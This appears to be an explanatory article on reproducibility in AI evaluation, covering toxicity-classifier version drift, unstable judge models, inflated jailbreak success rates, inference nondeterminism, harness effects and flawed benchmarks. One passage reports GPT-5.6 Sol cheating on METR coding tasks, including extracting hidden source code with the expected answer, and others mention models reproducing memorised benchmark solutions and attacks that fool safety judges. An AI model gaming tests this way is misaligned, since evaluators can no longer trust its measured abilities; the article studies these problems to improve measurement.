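Under the old version, 24 percent of A's replies and 15 percent of B's count as harmful. Under the new one, the figures are 8 and 14 percent, so A now looks safer than B, although the replies are the same. A's figure falls so far because 160 of its replies were just above the threshold. If the researchers knew about the change, they could restore all the old labels by lowering the threshold to 0.45. But real updates raise some scores and lower others, and then no new threshold can restore all the old labels.

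### The Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered the Perspective API since 2017. The API is an interface through which other programs can request a score for "toxicity", roughly rudeness that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It was free, and researchers adopted it widely. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

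Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports how such changes had affected published results. The study started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The dataset's makers had scored sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts with Perspective again in February 2023.

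| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 ("toxic") | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences at 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

The average prompt score fell by only 0.10, but the number of toxic prompts fell by almost half. The paper's text gives the drop as 49 percent, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts in the table give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

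Many of the changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while scores for several prompts with unusual obscenities rose. The newer version may well have measured toxicity better, but problems arose when people compared its scores with older ones.

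HELM, a benchmark run at Stanford University, unintentionally compared scores from different versions of Perspective. It scored each language model's continuations when the model joined the benchmark, and kept those scores as more models joined. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old and covered 37 models, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations with a single version of Perspective. The share labelled toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. With first place being the least toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6 percent but dropped two places. The top of the table barely changed, and models from Cohere, whose research lab employed some of the paper's authors, led it before and after.

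Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and they also used the classifier's scores to sort the prompts. Models looked more toxic when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both the prompts and the continuations than when they rescored only the continuations. Presumably the prompts that still scored above 0.5 were the harsher ones and drew harsher continuations.

Changes to the classifier affected newer research too. For UDDIA, a method of making language models less toxic, the published average of the highest score among 25 continuations was 33.2 percent. A few months later, the same texts averaged 23.6 percent on this measure. Anyone who scored a rival method with the later version and compared the result with the published figure could have claimed an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from the classifier.

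Pozzobon and colleagues could find all this because other researchers had published their models' outputs. But they could not run the 2020 version, so they could not establish whether any particular score from 2020 was right for the version that produced it, which makes the question undecidable in Zhao's terms.

Even with a frozen version, it would have been unclear what the scores meant. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a text that scores 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of being toxic in such a dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where only 5 percent of comments are toxic, the odds fall to (7 ÷ 3) × (5 ÷ 95), or about 0.12, which is a chance of about 11 percent. Scores also differed across languages. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored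 0.97.

### The end of the service

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will keep Perspective active until 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. It gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the shutdown.

Until the closure, researchers can follow Pozzobon and colleagues' main advice and rescore old outputs together with new ones. After that, only people with access to Jigsaw's models will be able to do this. Studies from 2020 are less affected because the version they used was already gone. The closure does more damage to recent studies, whose scores outsiders might still have reproduced. It also harms future comparisons, because researchers will no longer be able to put new models on the same scale as old ones.

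Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some posts from online platforms may no longer be available. A developer can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive does not cover future model outputs. To let others score those with Perspective, Jigsaw would have to release the model, which Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do.

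### Classifiers that users can download

Some hosted services carry the same risk. For example, OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" in its moderation service. Other classifiers, such as Detoxify, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, have open weights, meaning anyone can download their parameters. A user can keep a copy that nobody else can retrain or withdraw, and publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that others can confirm they have the same copy.

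A classifier's labels can change even if its weights are frozen. The prompts for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma include a definition of harmful content, so rewording the definition may change the labels. Hartmann and colleagues complain that people track versions of these prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models.

The threshold and the surrounding software also affect toxicity results. The RealToxicityPrompts paper defines a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, but its code requires more than 0.5. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention. HELM counted identical toxic continuations once but still divided by all five continuations, so a model that gave the same toxic answer five times had a toxic share of 20 percent instead of 100.

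### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. It can follow almost any written instructions, so researchers use it to assess things that a fixed toxicity score cannot measure, such as whether a reply helps someone build a weapon. Its grades can change with the model version or the wording of the instructions, and they can also vary by chance.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They used downloaded weights so that nothing else could change unnoticed.

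- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread).
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals. On the ordinary ones, the difference was small enough to be chance.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. Of the proposals that a user would have selected as the top 30 percent, 59 percent changed from the previous version.

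The Mistral judge still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so anyone who read a few of them would probably not have noticed a problem. Rewording its instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the spread in its scores. The same change had no effect on the older version.

Hosted judges can shift even more. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that the share of conference submissions the judge would accept fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Repeating the test with the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers, so a user who checked the judge only by rerunning it would have thought it very stable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version updates it examined changed how severely the models scored essays, in no consistent direction.

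These studies concern papers, proposals and essays, and the shifts may differ in size when judges grade safety. But the studies show that a newer judge isn't reliably stricter, so nobody can correct old scores by assuming it is.

The amount of disagreement between repeated runs of the same version varies widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of three judges on a set of conversational questions, yet it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had a judge repeat its scoring ten times. The variation was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that fixing the judge's version does not remove this noise.

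A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges with human ratings. Llama 3 8B repeated the exact same scores 97.3 percent of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 92.3 percent, but Qwen agreed better with people. On mathematics answers, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for Llama.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels. The researchers attacked four language models with harmful requests and had people label 6,642 of the replies on a scale from refusal to full compliance. On a subset in which half the replies were harmful, the judges' average accuracy was between 50 and 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified only 45 percent of one model's replies to plain harmful requests.

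The safety judges would have done better on a complete set of replies. People labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. This selection does less to excuse the judges' errors in published attack results, because those results count the flagged replies. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper's text accidentally swaps the harmful and harmless percentages.) Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

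### Attack success rates

Researchers often summarise such tests as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply, according to a judge. They use this rate to claim that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons often fail because the rates measure different things or the judge makes different errors on each model.

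They give an example in which two models are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Each model gives a harmful reply to half of the requests. Per 100 replies, their figures imply these counts:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
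| Reported attack success rate | 46 percent | 60 percent |

The reported rate adds the harmful replies that the judge catches to the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × share of harmful replies flagged + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless replies flagged

For model D, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Model D looks much less safe than model C only because the judge flags its replies more readily. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

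The number of attempts can distort a comparison even with a perfect judge. One study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for an established one called GCG. The new attack got 392 replies to each request and counted as a success if the best one passed the judge, while GCG got only one reply. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and got a success rate of 83 percent. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

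More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it mistakenly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and a single flag among 392 attempts counts as a success, the reported success rate will be about 32 percent for a model that never gives a harmful reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of inflation with an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

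Some of the requests are not harmful. In one widely cited test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the set's ten requests about political activities a clear breach of OpenAI's rules. Answering the other nine raises a model's attack success rate, though there is arguably little wrong with answering them.

### Records for checking a label

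Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the logs from earlier studies lacked the detail they needed. Besides the records that the loan score called for, anyone who wants to check a label later needs:

- any cut made to the text before scoring, and the request that led to the text
- a hash for downloaded weights, or the date of the query for a hosted service
- the full instructions or definition of harm, and settings such as the random seed
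- the raw score or the judge's full answer, as well as the label
- whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as harmful
- the number of attempts, and the rule for combining them into one result.

Storing the raw score lets a checker try other thresholds without running the classifier again. But if a hosted classifier has changed and nobody kept the old model, the checker can only use the stored records to confirm that the label follows from the score.

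A control set can at least reveal that a classifier has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it each time they add a model, and rescore the older models too if the scores change. When the control set also has human labels, it can show whether the classifier got better or worse. Zhang and Yang propose a similar test that requires only about 200 gradings for new judges.

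Companies that run live filters can object that publishing these details would help people evade them. Someone with the weights, the definition of harm and the threshold could test rewordings privately until one passed, without sending the operator any suspicious messages. The danger is real, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which automated attacks made judges rate every harmful output as safe.

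This is a good reason to keep a live filter's settings private, but the operator can still store each version and let an auditor rerun disputed cases in confidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar confidential review for test material that is too dangerous to release. The objection to publishing is weaker for a classifier that only grades tests, because no user is trying to get a message past it. Developers might still train their models to score well on a grader they know, so the test's organisers may prefer to release it only after the results are in.

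## Running a language-model benchmark twice

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator can run the same model on the same questions with the same grader and still get a different score, because a language model may answer a question differently each time. On a large benchmark, this usually changes the score only slightly. The largest differences between two teams' results tend to come from the teams' choices, such as the software they used to run the model.

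### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. With random sampling, a token with a probability of 40 percent is picked four times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

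In practice, running a benchmark twice often doesn't give the same result, because computers round. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The probabilities in a language model come from very long sums, so changing the order of addition changes the probabilities slightly.

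Researchers disagree about what changes the order of calculations. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the way graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel, in an order that depends on how the hardware schedules them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The company had a GPU multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

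Its own explanation is that server load varies. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up one request's sum from start to finish. Doing this with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The same request can therefore be rounded differently depending on how busy the server is. The server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same batch again, but users can't see or control what other people send.

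These tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report that one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" led "know" by 46.65 percent to 46.64. Once the model has written "have" instead of "know", it computes every later token from a different text, and the two answers can become very different.

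### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

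Thinking Machines then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers differently for different batch sizes, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after one improvement. The company had not put much work into making the new code fast, so others may be able to speed it up.

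Even with the fix, a different GPU or software version can round differently, so anyone checking a result later needs to match those too. Only whoever runs the server can install the fix, so an outside evaluator who sends questions to a developer's hosted model has to accept whatever the developer uses.

### What rounding does to scores

Eighty different biographies of Feynman could all be equally accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how much a benchmark score would change. Yuan and colleagues measured this change on four small models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ran each one at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format, and FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps far more digits.

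The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
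| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a near-tie has more chances to occur and more text to affect. The figure of 9.15 points is large, but it comes from only 12 set-ups and may be too high. On a test with 30 problems, it amounts to fewer than three answers, and a model with an independent 50% chance of getting each problem right would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

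When the first model used BF16, more than 90 percent of its MATH500 answers differed somewhere in their text between set-ups, yet its score varied by only about one point. Evidently, most of the differences either did not change whether the final answer was right or cancelled out. An auditor therefore needs much tighter control over the hardware to reproduce a transcript word for word than to confirm the score.

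With FP32, only 2.2 percent of those answers differed, but the format doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method with less overhead, which adds less than 4 percent to the response time on one type of GPU. It reduces the differences but doesn't eliminate them.

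Averaging many randomly sampled answers also helps. When Yuan and colleagues gave the first DeepSeek model 16 attempts at each AIME problem in BF16, its average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 attempts, this fell to 0.4 points, less than the 0.7 they measured with FP32, so the number format no longer seemed to matter. They did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters, which may behave differently.

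### The standard error of a score

Even a model that never changed its answers would have an uncertain score, because the questions are only a sample of those the test's makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of 198 difficult science questions. A model that gets 190 right scores 96 percent, with a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 198) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. A rough 95 percent range extends two standard errors either side of the score, so the model would probably score between 93 and 99 percent on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

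A rival model answers 186 questions correctly and scores 94 percent, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(1.4² + 1.7²) = 2.2 points. The two-point lead is smaller than that, and two equally good models would often differ by two points by chance.

But both models answered the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students' exam results. A ten-point difference means more if both sat the same exam than if one of them sat last year's, which may have been easier. When two models' scores are close, the standard error of their difference on a shared set of questions is approximately

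standard error of the difference ≈ √(questions on which only one model is right) ÷ n.

If the rival missed the same 8 questions as the leader and 4 more, the models differ on only 4 questions, and the standard error of the lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.0. If they never missed the same question, they differ on 20, and the standard error is 2.3 points. The totals are 96 and 94 percent in both cases, so the results for each question are needed to tell how uncertain the lead is.

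Even in the favourable case, the evidence is weak. If the models were equally good, each of the 4 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and all 4 would favour the same model one time in eight. A two-point lead near the top of a 198-question test amounts to 4 answers, which is too few for any analysis to show much.

Pairing helps more when evaluators also collect several answers to each question and average the scores. Wang distinguishes the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to a model's changing answers, and averaging reduces only the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, an ordinary comparison of two models that each solve about half the tasks can detect a lead of 11 percentage points or more. Comparing the models task by task lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

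Treating repeated answers as independent can also make the standard error too small. Someone who runs the 198 questions ten times might count the results as 1,980 separate answers and report a standard error of 0.4 points. If the model gave the same answers every time, the nine extra runs added no information and the standard error is still 1.4 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another researcher, Messing, found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If a reported standard error of 1.4 points is 60 percent too small, the correct figure is 3.5 points.

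*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors and, when comparing models, question-by-question differences. It advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier results. As Wang notes, a lower temperature can change a model's average score, so the steadier score may no longer describe the model that people will use.

### The same model in different software

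A harness is the software around a model in a test. It sets the prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts and grading. If two teams use different harnesses, their scores may stay far apart no matter how many times each team repeats its test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of this to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

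OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and it recommends that other evaluators use the same settings when they compare models. But two months later, ARC Prize ran its own tests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and also found a large effect.

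ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the benchmark's semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

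| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The gap is at least 35 points at every level of reasoning effort. Reasoning effort affects the score a great deal with the Standard harness, where "none" oddly did better than "low", but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

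Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a customer could get from the model with its maker's tools. Problems arise when people compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra was still far ahead, but about 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

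ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and its testing code is open. The Provider Adapter is still harder to audit, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it carries from one action to the next. A log of the visible messages would therefore lack part of what determined each move, and an outsider could not rerun the test without OpenAI's servers.

### One set of attempts, three results

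A scoring rule can change a result as much as a harness can. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

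METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods not allowed in the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
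|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives credit for an answer the model may have copied. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on, which explains the very wide range.

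Anyone with METR's records and rules could presumably reproduce all three figures, but METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The results depend on how much cheating METR caught, because an undetected cheat counts as an ordinary success. METR also suspects that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The reliability of developers' own scores therefore matters.

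### Rerunning developers' scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs of the test. For each of eight developers, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
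| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

No pair of scores differs by more than three points, and Epoch found none of the differences statistically significant. It saw no sign that developers had inflated their results, for instance by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but Epoch looked at only one model per developer and warns that other benchmarks may give different results.

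The test could have missed small exaggerations, because with a standard error of 2.7 points it flags a published score only if the score is more than 5 points off. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven models scored higher in the developer's version, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favour. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least six of seven would favour the developers about one time in sixteen. There may be an innocent reason, such as developers knowing which prompts suit their models.

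Epoch's standard errors appear to include uncertainty from the choice of questions, but that choice affected both sets of scores because Epoch and the developers used the same questions. If developers published their models' answers to each question, Epoch could compare the two runs question by question and detect much smaller differences.

### Reproducible scores from faulty questions

Agreement between two test runs shows nothing about the quality of the questions, because both teams use the same answer key.

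SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and it must write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. The grading is automatic, so an evaluator who reruns the tests on the same fixes should get about the same score.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). In 49 of those 82, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix with any other name failed.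 In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the faulty ones would make up 16.4 percent of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent.

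Models can pass the faulty tests if they have memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini did so for one problem from its identification number alone. Rerunning the benchmark would not separate the effect of memorised solutions, which raise a model's score, from that of overly strict tests, which lower it.

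OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after its next audit, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgments, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. A parallel review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

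These counts imply that models were passing broken tasks. The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks, or 80.3 percent. By the first count only 531 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution.

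Mathematics tests contain errors too. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores from before and after such a correction come from different tests with almost the same name, much like toxicity scores from two versions of Perspective. Evaluators who have kept the models' answers can regrade them where only the answer key was wrong, but they have to run the models again on any question that has changed.

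### What evaluators should record

In July 2026, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published guidance for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated tests of language models and asks evaluators to keep:

- full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of its interactions with the test environment
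- separate logs of any judge model that graded the answers
- the model version, the company that served it, and any known details of how it did so
- the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompts and settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on
- the number of attempts at each question and the rule for combining them
- the purpose of each run, such as debugging, tuning or the final test
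- the settings they tried and rejected, with their reasons.

It also tells them to report the uncertainty of their results, and warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero.

Records of rejected settings matter because a team that tries ten prompts and reports the best score tends to overstate the model's ability. The network therefore asks evaluators to adjust their prompts on one group of questions and calculate the final score on another. It suggests 20 to 30 percent of the questions as a starting point for the final group. On a small benchmark, this makes the score less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and a score of 96 percent on those has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 on the full benchmark. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

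The guidance also suggests that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, because a hosting company may run a model in a degraded form. This is sensible, but evaluators who look for bugs only when their score is lower than the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer, and their results could look more independent than they are. Recording every correction, as the guidance requires, would at least let readers see whether this had happened.

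The guidance leaves tests of AI agents, such as ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks, to other documents, although it says that many of its practices apply to these tests too. It does not list the type and number of GPUs or the batch size among the things to record, but evaluators who run models on their own machines could easily add them. With a hosted model, evaluators have to trust the company about which version it ran, unless the company can supply a cryptographic proof.

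The network asks evaluators to keep their logs but does not require them to publish any. Full transcripts may contain dangerous material or test questions that need to stay secret. A list of the question numbers each model got right reveals much less and takes up little space. With such a list, an outsider could compare two models question by question and recalculate their scores after someone finds a broken question.

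## Safety claims in system cards

AI developers usually want a benchmark score to support the broader conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. They argue for this conclusion in system cards, documents published at release that report the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Outsiders have much less information for checking this conclusion than for checking a benchmark score.

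### From a score to a safety claim

Suppose a developer gives its new model 40 hacking tasks. The developer's safety policy forbids release if the model solves 20 or more. The developer reports, "The model solved 12 of 40 tasks and is safe enough to release."

To check the result of 12, an outsider needs the tasks, the grading rule, the harness, the settings, the model version and the logs. The conclusion about safety also requires an argument that the tasks resemble what attackers would attempt, that the test drew out the model's full ability, that 20 is a sensible limit, and that customers will get the same model that was tested.

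Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces checking a claim to three questions: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and what evidence connects the two? "Safe enough", like creditworthiness, is too abstract to measure directly, and it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which no test can determine.

Vishwarupe and colleagues treat a claim as a safety claim if its authors use it to argue that a model is ready for release, stays below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. They list the materials that different claims require and what developers typically leave out.

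| Claim | Materials needed to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts | Prompts, judge's instructions, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to graders, reasons for the threshold |
| Outside testers found no significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Test procedure, threshold and reasons for it, scope of the test set | Procedure and reasons for the threshold |
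| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, graders' qualifications, scoring criteria | A precise method and any independent access |

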